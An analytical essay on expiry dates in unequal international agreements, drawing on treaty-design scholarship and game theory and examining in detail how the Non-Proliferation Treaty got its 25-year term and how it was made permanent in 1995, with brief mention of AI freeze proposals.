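# Sunset clauses and time-limited restrictions: the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Iran nuclear deal and proposals for an AI freeze

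## What an expiry date does in an unequal agreement

Many international agreements restrict what states may build, test or sell, and some of these restrictions end on a date set in the text. Often these restrictions are unequal, because they bind one party more tightly than another or hold an existing gap in place. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which recognizes five states as nuclear powers and forbids nuclear weapons to every other member, had an initial term of 25 years. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran limited Iranian uranium enrichment, with different limits due to end in different years. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 allowed Japan fewer warships than Britain or the United States, also for a set number of years. Proposals for an agreement to freeze frontier AI at current levels raise the same question of whether to set an end date.

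An end date may persuade the party disadvantaged by a limit to sign, since ten years of inferiority are easier to accept than permanent inferiority. But it also lets every party prepare for the limit's end. A government that expects a limit to end on 1 January can plan its factories, crews and designs for that date, and has to assume that its rivals are doing the same. Below, "the leader" means the state that is ahead when a limit begins, and "a follower" means a state that is behind.

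### Terms, clauses and defaults

A treaty might allow one state 100 missile launchers and its rival 60, and provide for inspections. If it has a fixed term of, say, fifteen years, the whole treaty binds for that period, and then the parties must renew, replace or drop it. A sunset clause ends a single restriction on a set date unless the parties prolong it, so the limits on launchers could end after ten years while inspections continue until year fifteen.

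A withdrawal clause lets one party leave a treaty before it ends. In *Flexibility in International Agreements*, the legal scholar Laurence Helfer classes limited duration as a collective way of ending obligations and withdrawal as a unilateral one. A bilateral treaty ends when one side leaves, but a multilateral treaty generally stays in force for the remaining parties. Most withdrawal clauses require notice, usually of six or twelve months, but no reasons. Helfer cites a count of 142 treaties in which 60 percent had a withdrawal clause, but fewer than half of the security treaties did. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may leave a treaty without such a clause only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies the right. The convention has thirteen articles, by the count Helfer gives in *Terminating Treaties*, that supply rules on ending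 treaties for parties that wrote none of their own.

Helfer compares exit clauses to an insurance policy because more states join, and accept deeper commitments, if they can get out of a deal that turns out badly. But when exit is easy, states are also tempted to leave whenever compliance becomes inconvenient, and partners who fear this invest less in complying themselves. An end date involves much the same trade-off, except that a state can wait for the term to run out instead of withdrawing and taking the blame.

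A review conference is a scheduled meeting at which the parties examine how the treaty is working. It does not end any restrictions by itself. A follower can use the meeting to complain, but that is worth much less to it than a known date on which the restrictions end.

The default on expiry determines whether the limits lapse or continue if the parties agree on nothing by the end date. It also determines which side has to persuade the other, so two treaties with the same end date can leave the follower in opposite positions. If the launcher ceilings lapse by default, the state with 100 must offer its rival something to stay at 60. If they continue by default, the state with 60 must offer something to change them.

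### Why states choose finite terms

Barbara Koremenos, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, explains finite terms by the parties' uncertainty over how an agreement's gains will be divided. In the model in *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), the parties expect to benefit but learn how the gains are divided only as the agreement operates. A limited term lets them renegotiate using what they have learned, and it is worth more when the division is more uncertain at the start. The model also allows for "noise", meaning variation in outcomes that is unrelated to the agreement. When there is a lot of noise, the parties learn little from experience, so a short term is much less useful. Koremenos's later article, *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), adds that states limit duration more often when they are averse to risk, and less often when doing so is burdensome.

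The evidence is a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series, the UN's register of treaties. *What's Left Out and Why?* (Koremenos 2012) lists 103 agreements on economics, 43 on the environment, 41 on human rights and 47 on security. One team of coders judged what problem each agreement had to solve, and a separate team recorded its terms, including those on duration, monitoring and exit. Most of the agreements have a finite term, including over 80 percent of the economic ones and just over half of the environmental ones (Koremenos, *The Continent of International Law*, 2016). About 60 percent of the sample involved high uncertainty of the relevant kind, and those agreements were more likely to have an end date.

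International agreements are not normally permanent, and permanence is not a reliable sign of seriousness. Koremenos (2019) points out in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* that a state may happily sign an indefinite treaty because the wording is too vague to demand much.

These figures bear less on unequal restrictions than the size of the sample suggests. In an earlier tabulation of 142 agreements, Koremenos (2009), in a working paper also called *The Continent of International Law*, rated 68 percent of the security agreements as symmetric and only 4 percent as profoundly asymmetric. There were 25 security agreements, so 4 percent is one agreement. The sample also contains only agreements that states concluded, so it cannot directly show talks that failed for lack of an expiry date. One would need to see those talks to confirm the stronger claim in *(Re)discovering the continent*, the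 opening chapter of the 2016 book, that under high uncertainty a finite term is a necessary condition for agreement. The case studies therefore matter more for that claim than the percentages do.

The clearest example is the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which set export quotas to raise and steady the price and relied on importing countries to police them. The quota shares also fixed each exporter's voting weight. Brazil, Colombia and other established South American exporters wanted shares that locked in their dominance. Production in many African states was growing fast and demand for their coffee was rising, so they wanted shares that could change. Koremenos argues that the dispute would have been intractable without an end date. With one, every exporter could accept the 1962 shares for a few years, because the shares would then be renegotiated. New agreements changed the distribution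 in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2 percent in the 1962 agreement to 30.8 percent in the 1983 one. The end date also helped bring in the United States, which disliked cartels but feared economic collapse in Latin America. It would probably not have joined an indefinite agreement.

So in this case the followers did consent because of the date, and they later gained something from it. Two features made that easier than it would be with weapons. First, both camps of exporters had good reason to want another agreement, because this one made them money. Igami (2015), in *Market Power in International Commodity Trade*, estimates that it raised the price of coffee 75 percent above the level that competing exporters would have reached, which transferred about $12 billion a year from consumers to exporting countries. Second, exporters who could not agree on new quotas would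 lose income but could negotiate again the following year, whereas a state whose rival acquires a decisive weapon in the year after expiry may not get that chance.

Copelovitch and Putnam raised a different difficulty in *Design in Context* (2014). They reanalysed the data from Koremenos's 2005 article and took into account whether the parties already had agreements with one another, which the article had left out. Parties with earlier agreements set time limits more often, and included exit clauses and third-party dispute settlement less often. Earlier agreements also altered how strongly uncertainty predicted a finite term. One plausible reading is that states which have renewed before can risk a short term because they expect another to follow. If so, Koremenos's result is least safe to apply to rivals with few earlier dealings, and these are the states most likely to be discussing a new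 kind of restriction.

### The last round

The case against expiry dates starts from enforcement. No court can compel a great power to keep a limit, and only 8 of the 47 security agreements in Koremenos's sample contain formal penalties. Restraint mostly depends on how the other parties would respond to a violation. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) models this as a repeated Prisoners' Dilemma, a game in which each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual restraint to mutual cheating. Each state leaves the other's spy satellites alone, for example, because it wants its own left alone. The threat of retaliation works only if the states expect to go on dealing with each other and care about what they would lose, a condition known as a long "shadow of the future".

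A known end date weakens the incentive to show restraint now for the sake of cooperation later. Suppose two rival states decide in each term of an agreement whether to respect a limit. If both respect it, each gets 3 points. If both break it, each gets 1. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and its rival gets 0. If the agreement is certain to end after ten terms, neither state can lose future cooperation by cheating in the tenth, so both cheat. In the ninth, both know that they will cheat in the tenth whatever they do now, so restraint would earn no later reward and they cheat then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier term, back to the first. Each state therefore gets 10 points in total, instead of the 30 it would have got if both had respected the limit throughout.

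The collapse depends on certainty about the end. Suppose instead that after each term the parties renew with probability *p*, and that cheating ends cooperation for good. A cheat gains 5 − 3 = 2 at once. It then loses 3 − 1 = 2 in each later term that the agreement would have lasted, and the expected number of those terms is *p* + *p*² + *p*³ and so on, which comes to *p*/(1 − *p*). Restraint holds when

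2*p*/(1 − *p*) ≥ 2,

that is, when *p* is at least one half. (If the agreement lapses, both states race for 1 a term whether or not anyone has cheated, so those years cancel out.) With a renewal chance of 0.8 a cheat can expect to forfeit four terms of cooperation, a loss of 8 for a gain of 2. With a chance of 0.25 the expected loss is only two thirds of a point, and cheating pays.

The parties' expectations about renewal therefore matter more than whether an agreement has an expiry date. A series of short agreements can have the same effect as a long one if everyone expects the series to continue, as with the coffee agreements or the four food-aid agreements that the United States and Taiwan concluded between 1957 and 1967.

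The threshold also rises with the gain from cheating. If cheating on a restrained rival yields 9 instead of 5, *p* must be at least three quarters. The calculation assumes that the victim can still retaliate. In a breakout, a state breaks the limit, openly or in secret, to gain a decisive capability before others can respond. If it succeeds, the state has no later punishment to fear, so even certain renewal would not deter it.

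Inspections help because they shorten the time between cheating and the response to it. The calculation above treats a whole term as a single move. If inspectors expose cheating within a year, each year of a ten-year term becomes a separate move, and a state that cheats in the final year risks losing all ten years of the next term and of any later ones. The condition becomes 20*p*/(1 − *p*) ≥ 2, which holds if the chance of renewal is at least one in eleven. Long terms and quick detection can therefore make up for a low chance of renewal, though the incentive to comply is still weakest in the final year.

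Leaving out an expiry date can also slow negotiations. Fearon's main argument is that a long shadow of the future makes states bargain harder, because they will have to live with the terms for longer. Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2015), in *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, looked for this effect in a random sample of agreements and found that those without a finite term took twice as long to negotiate as those with one or with an otherwise short life. The difference is in the direction Fearon's model predicts, but the expiry date may not explain all of it, since states may choose short terms for easy subjects that they would settle quickly anyway. For an urgent restriction, a time-limited agreement this year may be worth more than a permanent one after several more years of talks.

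### Promises from a party that expects to grow stronger

A shift in power can spoil an agreement even if nobody cheats. Koremenos describes a commitment problem as one in which an actor's best plan today will no longer be its best plan later. Between states, this often happens because their relative strength changes. Suppose two states divide something worth 10 a year. Today the leader could impose a split of 7 to 3, but in ten years the follower will be its equal and could insist on 5 to 5. The follower may sincerely promise to accept 3 for ever, but in year ten keeping that promise will mean giving up 2 a year, and the leader will no longer be able to enforce it. The leader can foresee this today, so it may refuse to sign, or may move against the follower while it still has the advantage. Rebels face a similar problem at the end of a civil war, when the peace terms require them to disarm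 and trust a government that will then be the only armed party.

An end date solves half of this problem. A promise to accept 3 for ten years is believable because the follower could not get more during those years anyway. The date limits the promise to the period when the follower has reason to keep it, which is close to Koremenos's point that a finite term can make a commitment more credible. The leader still has to worry about year eleven. Whether the leader gains or loses by waiting depends on what the limit covers. A limit that slows the follower's growth gives the leader more time. But if it restricts only one form of strength while the follower builds up others, the leader may be in a worse position when it expires than at the start. The follower, in turn, fears that the leader will use those years to make a temporary lead permanent.

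Koremenos's uncertainty argument is weakest for unequal agreements. It works best when neither party knows who will benefit more from later events, since both then want the chance to renegotiate. If both can see that the follower is gaining on the leader, the follower wants an early expiry date and the leader wants a late one or none, so they also fight over the length of the term.

### Cheating and preparation

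As an end date approaches, a state can cheat or prepare for expiry, and the two are easily confused. Cheating means doing what the agreement still forbids. Preparing means using the years of the limit for permitted work that will let the state move fast when the limit ends. For example, a quota on coffee exports does not by itself stop a grower from planting trees, and a ceiling on launchers does not stop a state from designing a better launcher, training crews and ordering steel.

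A state can have good reason to prepare for a lapse even when it has no good reason to cheat. Suppose the same two rivals face a renewal chance of 0.7, which the earlier calculation showed is high enough to give them ample reason to keep the limit. Preparing lowers a state's score by 0.25 points per term. If the agreement lapses and only one state has prepared, that state gains one extra point in the first term of racing and the other loses one. Since the chance of a lapse is 0.3, preparing is worth an expected 0.3 points to each state, whatever the other does, which is more than the 0.25 it gives up. Both therefore prepare, and if the agreement lapses they race from equal positions, each worse off than if neither had prepared.

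Cheating and preparation also need different remedies. Against cheating, a treaty can offer inspections and the threat of retaliation. Neither works against legal preparation, because inspectors who find a permitted stockpile of parts have no violation to report, and a state that punishes its rival for permitted work is itself breaking the agreement. To restrain preparation, negotiators must either extend the limit to parts, designs or training, which makes it more intrusive and harder for the follower to accept, or change how the limit ends. They can make it continue by default, or replace the expiry date with a relaxation condition, a test that a party must meet before the limit loosens.

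Preparation may also be hard to interpret. A state that builds up permitted capacity could be planning to race as soon as the restrictions expire, or could be protecting itself in case a rival does. If each state takes the other's precautions as a sign that the other will not renew, both will lower their estimate of *p*. Once that estimate falls from 0.7 to below one half, cheating also becomes worthwhile, possibly years before the term ends.

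## Why the Non-Proliferation Treaty was given a 25-year term

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and came into force on 5 March 1970. Under the treaty, states that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states. These are the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Any other state joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

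Article I bars the five recognized nuclear-weapon states from giving nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and from helping a non-nuclear state to acquire them. Article II bars the other parties from making or receiving them. Those parties must also open their civil nuclear programmes to inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which the five need not do. In exchange, Article IV recognizes an "inalienable" right to peaceful nuclear energy, and under Article VI every party undertakes to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament. The ban on new nuclear powers applied in full from the start, while the promise to negotiate on disarmament had no deadline. How long the treaty would last therefore mattered a great deal to the states giving up the option of building nuclear weapons.

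### Drafts with no end date

The United States and the Soviet Union jointly chaired the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, the Geneva forum for the talks, and wrote most of the text. Both wanted a permanent treaty. The American draft of August 1965 was to remain in force "indefinitely". The Soviet draft of September 1965 and the identical drafts that the two governments presented on 24 August 1967 were to be of "unlimited duration". Shaker (1980) notes in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* that the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 had used the same phrase. That treaty was also the model for the withdrawal clause, which allowed a party to leave on three months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardized its "supreme interests".

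Italy and West Germany led the opposition to unlimited duration. *The NPT Withdrawal Clause and its Negotiating History* (Nielsen and Simpson, 2004) draws on a study co-written by the American negotiator George Bunn to distinguish three motives.

The two governments wanted to keep open the possibility of a European nuclear force. In the early 1960s the United States had proposed a jointly run NATO force that would give West Germany a say in nuclear decisions without weapons of its own. It dropped the proposal in order to reach a treaty with Moscow, but the hope of a European force survived. In Rome, Albonetti's *Memo on US NPT Proposal* (1966) had already raised the idea of a "European clause". An internal note by the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *The Question of the Non-proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1968), reports that the Americans told their allies that a federated Western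 Europe could still become a nuclear power, but that the treaty ruled out a force shared among separate states. Federation was a distant prospect at best, so a permanent ban might rule out a European force for good.

They also objected to any promise without a time limit. The Italian delegate, Caracciolo, told the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament in Geneva on 24 October 1967 that "it is not the lot of man to pledge eternity", and compared unlimited duration to an "iron corset" that would burst as conditions changed (*Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Forty-First Meeting*, 1967). Documents in the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008) show that West German officials feared the NPT might outlast the North Atlantic Treaty, leaving them with neither an American nuclear guarantee nor the right to find a substitute.

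The third objection was to dividing the world permanently into nuclear haves and have-nots. Some officials in the Italian Foreign Ministry thought that forgoing nuclear weapons permanently meant permanent "second class" status for Italy and Italians. Switzerland was not on the committee but wrote to it in November 1967 that non-nuclear states could not commit themselves indefinitely if the nuclear powers failed to limit their own arms. Italy argued that a right to leave at the end of a fixed term would be the most effective way to make the nuclear powers disarm.

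Henry Owen, the head of policy planning at the State Department, had noticed this resentment well beyond Europe. In an April 1967 memorandum, published in Burr (2018), *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments*, he wrote of a "fear of being frozen indefinitely into second class status". Mexico shared the concern but in September 1967 proposed a different remedy, an article obliging the nuclear powers to negotiate an end to testing and weapons manufacture, and the liquidation of their stockpiles. The superpowers reduced this to the looser wording of Article VI.

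Each of these objections could have been met separately, with an exemption for Europe, an easier exit or a firm duty to disarm. An end date addressed each one less fully, but it partly addressed all three, and the superpowers gave up nothing during the term.

### The memorandum of 5 July 1967

Italy first tried to put an end date in the withdrawal clause. On 5 July 1967 Robert Kranich of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) gave the American reply to Rinaldo Petrignani, a counsellor at the Italian embassy in Washington. ACDA's *Italian Proposal for Modification of Withdrawal Provision* (1967) contains the American talking paper, the Italian texts and a record of the conversation.

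The draft treaty already provided for a review conference after five years, and Italy offered three ways to attach an exit to it:

- Parties that raised no objection after the conference would count as having confirmed their membership.
- The treaty would have unlimited duration only for parties that tacitly confirmed it. A party that did not want to confirm would have six months after the conference to give notice, and would be out three months later.
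- A party could leave on the same timetable if it judged that the treaty's purposes or provisions "are not being fulfilled".

The first two wordings required no reason for leaving, and the third let each party judge for itself. The United States thought all three cut the treaty's life to five years. The Soviet Union would refuse them because it insisted that only a threat to supreme interests could justify withdrawal. Early departures could also wreck the treaty. It had taken so long to negotiate that a replacement would probably come only after a gap, and by then there might be new nuclear powers.

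The talking paper, an official document from 1967, then discussed what parties would do before the five years were up. If they knew they could leave freely, they could make "preliminary preparations" while still members and leave at the first opportunity. Even governments that didn't want a bomb might feel they had "no alternative" but to prepare, in case unfriendly neighbours were doing so.

Petrignani answered that inspections would deal with this. Kranich disagreed, because the treaty prohibited only the manufacture of weapons, not preparations for it. Parties could run power reactors and stockpile plutonium, and inspectors could check only that nobody diverted the material to weapons. A short term made it more likely that some parties would make such preparations, because they would be unsure what the others intended. Petrignani said he now understood the "eight months pregnant" argument,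 which referred to a state that had legally done nearly all the work for a bomb and could finish soon after leaving the treaty.

Kranich thought a ban on preparing to make nuclear weapons, as well as on making them, was "non-negotiable" and "impossible to police". The first difficulty was that civil and military work overlap so much. Reactors produce plutonium in their fuel as they run. By Shaker's figures, a research reactor of 24 megawatts thermal, such as Israel's at Dimona, could make 7.2 kilograms in a year of 300 days at full power, and a Nagasaki-type bomb needs about 5.8. The plutonium still has to be separated chemically, but American policy treated separation as a peaceful activity so long as the IAEA inspected it. Industrial countries such as Italy and West Germany also opposed any restriction on their nuclear industries, so a treaty that banned this work would have lost the states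 whose signatures it most needed. Nuclear Policy 101 (2021), a teaching resource, adds that the negotiators left largely undefined how the right to peaceful energy applied to making nuclear explosive fuels.

Policing was even harder, because inspectors can weigh plutonium and compare the result with the records, but they cannot detect a weapon design or a trained team that way. In May 1968 the political scientist Richard Rosecrance told the State Department that a party to the treaty could legally stockpile fissile material, test implosion techniques with ordinary explosives, experiment with fast reactor assemblies and develop nuclear propulsion for warships.

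Rosecrance's list also shows a weakness in the American argument, because the things on it were legal whatever the treaty's length, and any party could leave on three months' notice. But a state using the withdrawal clause has to tell the Security Council which events threaten it, and it usually has to leave by itself. The Italian plan would have let every party leave during the same few months without a serious explanation, so governments would have had to plan for their neighbours' exit as well as their own. William Foster, the director of ACDA, told the Senate in 1968 that "whenever there is a deadline there will be an incentive" for nations to consider going nuclear straight after it.

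### The compromise

Italy tried again in October 1967, this time in public. It proposed that the treaty should last X years and then renew automatically for every party that had not given six months' notice of leaving. Delegations could suggest a value for X. Caracciolo accepted the opposing argument that under a short term non-nuclear states would never become "truly converted" to nuclear disarmament because the expiry date would be so close, but he thought the drawbacks of an unlimited term were just as serious.

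On 18 January 1968 the superpowers presented identical new drafts with a provision that became Article X.2. It called for a conference 25 years after the treaty took effect to decide how much longer it should last. The superpowers had not wanted this, but according to the National Security Archive, Washington "acceded to 25 years" because Italy, West Germany and others insisted on a limit. Twenty-five years may have been chosen because the nuclear era was itself barely that old, and the next quarter-century looked likely to bring at least as much change.

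Hardly anyone outside the two superpowers liked the 25-year term. Spain preferred 20 years and West Germany reportedly five or ten. Italy asked for automatic renewal every 25 years, with a right to leave at each renewal date. Canada and the United States opposed this because it would let states leave without explaining why to the Security Council. The treaty therefore kept the 25-year date but did not give states a right to leave on it.

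Australia thought even 25 years was too long. Prime Minister John Gorton told the American secretary of state, Dean Rusk, in April 1968 that Australia could not give up the nuclear option for that long when it "cannot know how the situation will develop in the area". Gorton doubted that the United States would protect Australia against nuclear blackmail, and Australian atomic energy officials were confident they could build a weapon at short notice. Brazil's ambassador spoke of a "technological freeze for 25 years". Israel's foreign minister, Abba Eban, also found the length a problem.

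The 25-year term in Article X.2 helped make the treaty's inequality acceptable to West Germany and Italy, but they were slow to join. Both signed in 1969, West Germany after Willy Brandt, who supported the treaty, had become chancellor. They ratified only in 1975, once the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) had reached its own inspection agreement with the IAEA. The change of government and the Euratom agreement probably mattered as much as the fixed term. India, Pakistan, Israel and Brazil were offered the same term and stayed out. India and Brazil objected that it gave the five nuclear-weapon states a licence to build up their own arsenals for a quarter of a century.

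### Whether the treaty could lapse

Article X.2 required a conference after 25 years to decide "whether the Treaty shall continue in force indefinitely" or be extended "for an additional fixed period or periods". The decision needed a majority of the parties, but the article sets no default if no majority forms.

The majority rule for extending the NPT is also strange in a security treaty. An ordinary amendment needs a majority that includes every nuclear-weapon party and every party on the IAEA's board, and it binds only the states that ratify it. An extension needs only a simple majority and binds every party, including those that voted against it. The treaty had 140 parties in 1989. At that size, 71 votes could have made it permanent for all of them, and the other 69 could have left only by invoking their supreme interests.

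Shaker, who was in the Egyptian delegation at Geneva, concluded that the conference could choose only among the listed extensions. It had no power to end the treaty outright, but it could choose one last fixed period, after which the treaty would stop. Graham (1989), in *The Duration of the Nuclear NonProliferation Treaty*, went further, arguing that if states boycotted the conference or it broke up without a decision, the treaty would continue until a majority agreed otherwise. In 1971 the French lawyer Georges Fischer had read the drafting history as allowing a majority to end the treaty after 25 years. Governments outside the Western camp sometimes spoke as if no vote were needed. India's prime minister, Rajiv Gandhi, told the United Nations in June 1988 that the treaty "expires in 1995" and called for a new one under which the nuclear powers would disarm by 2010. Nigeria also spoke of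 expiry in 1995.

Graham was general counsel of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) and so not a neutral reader, though the article gave only his personal views. The drafting history mostly supports his reading. Egypt said in February 1968 that it could accept the clause only if the clause could not end the treaty after 25 years, and Graham found no country in the negotiations that took the opposite view. The text supports him less, because it would be odd to hold a conference on whether to extend a treaty that would continue anyway.

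The dispute mattered because a deadlock at the conference would favour the nuclear powers if Graham was right and the discontented states if Gandhi was. Graham also held that the conference could not attach new conditions to an extension, because that would amount to amending the treaty, which the nuclear powers could veto.

### From 1970 to 1995

States mostly joined the treaty as 1995 drew nearer, whereas the American memorandum had predicted that an approaching end date would push parties into preparations. Membership rose from 91 in 1975 to 110 in 1980, 128 in 1985 and 138 in 1990, according to the Acronym Institute's *The NPT and Early RevCons* (2000). India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa developed nuclear weapons capabilities in these years or shortly before, but none of them belonged to the treaty at the time.

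Some members broke the rules, although Graham wrote in 1989 that the parties had kept to the treaty. Inspectors uncovered a secret Iraqi weapons programme after the 1991 Gulf War, and North Korea, a member since 1985, announced its withdrawal in 1993 and then suspended it. Both were cheating, not waiting for the treaty's 25-year term to end in 1995. South Korea's interest in a bomb in the 1970s followed American troop withdrawals, which fits Rosecrance's forecast that the United States' military presence abroad would do more than the treaty's clauses to restrain such states.

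Preparing for a weapon is much harder to trace when a country takes only steps the treaty permits. Japan developed the ability to separate plutonium, and the United States confirmed Japan's right to do so in a 1988 agreement. A government might want a plutonium separation plant for energy, in case it later decided to build a weapon, or for both reasons, and the plant would look the same. No party is known to have prepared a weapon for 1995, when the treaty's initial term ended, but there would probably be no record of it if one had taken only permitted steps.

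This is also not a fair test of what Kranich told Petrignani, because he was warning about a date on which any party could walk out, and the final treaty contained no such date. A state that wanted a bomb in 1995 could not assume it would be free to build one. Most of the states keenest to keep that option had also stayed outside the treaty, so its members were the states least likely to prepare.

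Under the Italian plan, by contrast, members could first have left freely after the 1975 review conference. India, which was outside the treaty, tested a nuclear device in May 1974, so every member in Asia would have had to decide whether to stay only about a year after a neighbour's test. This makes the American fear look reasonable, although it does not prove that any of them would have left.

### The term as a trial period

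Part of the NPT record fits Koremenos's view that a finite term gives states a chance to learn and then renegotiate. According to the Acronym Institute, Italy, West Germany and other West European states were unsure that the treaty would stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and did not want a permanent obligation if other states acquired them with impunity. Switzerland wanted a fixed term, followed by a conference on renewal, so that it could first see what the nuclear powers did about their own arsenals.

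But everyone knew in 1968 which five states would keep their weapons. This was the treaty's main inequality, and India and Brazil objected to it. A trial period could show them whether the five would disarm, but they did not need one to learn who benefited more from the treaty. Twenty-five years is also hard to explain as a trial period, because five years would have taught Italy something useful about the treaty, and the review conferences already let members take stock at that interval. The length makes more sense as a compromise between states that wanted a short term and two superpowers that wanted no time limit.

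A trial also needs a way to act on the result, and the NPT is least like a trial in this respect. When the coffee agreement ran out, exporters could negotiate new quotas or decline to join again. Under Article X.2, an NPT member that judged the trial a failure could do neither, because the conference could change the treaty's length but not its terms, and a majority could bind that member indefinitely. Italy proposed automatic renewal with members free to leave, which would have created a real trial period, and the United States rejected the proposal for that reason.

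The clause gave the non-nuclear states a vote that the nuclear powers would one day need if they wanted to make the treaty permanent. States could ask for something in return for that vote, even if they could not write their demands into the extension itself. Nigeria was already doing so in October 1988, when it called for a protocol with legally binding assurances against nuclear attack and warned that without one some states might have "no incentive" to extend the treaty.

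## How the Non-Proliferation Treaty became permanent in 1995, and what the bargain delivered

The conference that Article X.2 required met in New York from 17 April to 12 May 1995, and 175 of the treaty's 178 parties attended. They had to decide how long to extend the treaty, and their choice would affect how much leverage the states without nuclear weapons had over the five that had them.

### The options

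If the treaty were extended indefinitely, the nuclear powers would never again need the votes of non-nuclear states to keep it in force. Those states could still complain at the review conferences held every five years, and could still withdraw by citing their supreme interests.

One further fixed period would, in theory, have given the non-nuclear states the most leverage. If the treaty ended when that period did, as Shaker thought it would, the nuclear powers would have to offer something for a replacement. But letting the treaty lapse would also free every non-nuclear state's neighbours to build weapons, so the states threatening a lapse would be harmed by it themselves. A fixed period would also have set a date when states could leave freely, which Washington had feared in 1967.

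The remaining option was a series of 25-year periods with a conference at the end of each. In the version Indonesia eventually submitted, a new period would begin automatically unless a majority of the parties voted against it. This would have given the discontented states little leverage, since few of them wanted the treaty to end. The nuclear powers would still have had to defend their record in 2020, and every 25 years after that, with the treaty's survival formally in question. Malaysia supported this plan. According to the United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995), the Malaysian delegate, Agam, said that rolling periods would have amounted to indefinite extension while keeping a legal basis for reviewing what the nuclear powers had done.

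Agam also gave figures to explain why this mattered. After 25 years of a treaty that obliged them to negotiate on disarmament, the five nuclear powers had more warheads than at the start. Between 1970 and 1995, the combined total of the two largest rose from 38,700 to 40,000, and that of the other three from 400 to almost 1,200. The United States and Russia had begun large reductions as the Cold War ended, so the trend was better than these totals suggest.

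### Ninety states out of 178

Article X.2 required a majority of all the parties, or 90 states, regardless of how many attended, so an absent state counted against every proposal. Onderco and Nuti (2020), in *Extending the NPT?*, report that barely half the parties came to a preparatory meeting in September 1994. This alarmed Western diplomats, whose own tallies showed too few votes for permanence. The book records a 2018 meeting in Rotterdam where historians questioned eight people who had taken part in the extension.

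The United States, its allies and Russia lobbied governments around the world to make the treaty permanent. The Russian diplomat Grigory Berdennikov recalled that they spent the first week of the conference trying and failing to convince delegations of the merits of permanence. They then decided to seek sponsors for a written proposal. If a majority of the parties sponsored it, Berdennikov said, "then the thing is done". Canada collected the sponsors.

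The parties had not agreed how to vote. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large grouping of mostly developing states, wanted a secret ballot because it feared pressure on its members. Western and East European states wanted an open roll-call. Jayantha Dhanapala, the Sri Lankan diplomat who presided over the conference, and Rydell recount in *Multilateral Diplomacy and the NPT* (2005) that the conference never resolved the dispute. A public list of sponsors still had much of the effect of an open vote, because a state that had signed could not easily change its position at the conference.

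States had submitted three drafts by the deadline on 5 May. Canada's draft, for indefinite extension without conditions, had 103 sponsors at that point according to the United Nations record (104 according to Dhanapala and Rydell), and eight more joined later. Indonesia and ten other states proposed the rolling 25-year periods, and three more joined them. Mexico, acting alone, proposed indefinite extension together with a list of disarmament measures and a tougher review process.

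The Canadian draft had 111 sponsors, 21 more than it needed, so its majority was clear without a vote. Dhanapala used this to avoid one. He drafted a decision stating that "a majority exists" for indefinite extension and that the treaty would therefore continue indefinitely. An earlier version began "Decides, by consensus", but Dhanapala removed those words because some delegations would acknowledge the majority without agreeing with it. The conference adopted the text on 11 May without a vote, and Malaysia immediately put on record that there had been no consensus.

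Malaysia said that a secret ballot would have gone differently, and Nigeria said that several more states would have backed rolling periods in a free and fair vote. To defeat the Canadian draft, 22 of its 111 sponsors would have had to abandon it. Some might have, since Dhanapala and Rydell say that many of them found the Mexican draft attractive, but that draft would also have made the treaty permanent. A secret ballot might have led to more concessions in return for permanence, but it is much less likely to have produced rolling periods, which had only 14 open supporters.

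### What the nuclear powers offered

The United States started making concessions before the conference met. The Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, was working on a treaty to ban all nuclear test explosions, and the United States had proposed a clause that would let parties leave it easily after ten years. It withdrew the proposal in January 1995. The clause would have been awkward to defend in New York, where the United States would be asking other states to give up nuclear weapons permanently while keeping the option to leave a limit on its own after ten years. The clause also resembled the easy exit from the NPT that Kranich had refused Italy in 1967.

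The Acronym Institute's *The Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2000) lists this among several moves by the nuclear powers shortly before the conference. Britain and France dropped their demand to be allowed some tests in exceptional circumstances. On 11 April the Security Council passed Resolution 984, on security assurances for non-nuclear members. Dhanapala and Rydell consider the American turn towards a test ban crucial, because non-aligned states had demanded one at every earlier review conference, and the 1990 conference had broken down over it. The approaching vote probably hurried the Americans, but it was not their only motive. Thomas Graham, the former ACDA lawyer and by now a senior member of the American delegation, recalled in Rotterdam that the administration had chosen a moratorium on testing in 1993, after a fierce internal fight.

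South Africa supplied the idea that made a deal possible. It had built nuclear weapons under apartheid, dismantled them, and joined the treaty in 1991. At an early preparatory meeting it argued for extending the treaty in rolling 25-year periods. The Acronym Institute says that South Africa could not unite enough of the Non-Aligned Movement behind this and, under pressure from the United States and its allies, came round to permanent extension with added measures. Its foreign minister, Alfred Nzo, announced the new position on 19 April. He proposed a stronger process for reviewing the treaty and a set of principles as a "yardstick" for measuring whether the parties, and the nuclear powers in particular, were doing what it required.

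The veterans in Rotterdam disagreed about whose idea the principles were. Sven Jurschewsky, who had run Canada's strategy, traced them to a conversation with the South African diplomat Peter Goosen at a pool table near Southampton. Abdul Minty, who was on the South African delegation, said they came out of an internal debate he had led, and that the diplomats had no authority to hold such talks. Other non-aligned states found it hard to reject a proposal from Nelson Mandela's government. When their representatives met in Bandung, Indonesia, on 25–27 April, South Africa and Benin argued for making the treaty permanent, and the meeting ended without a common position.

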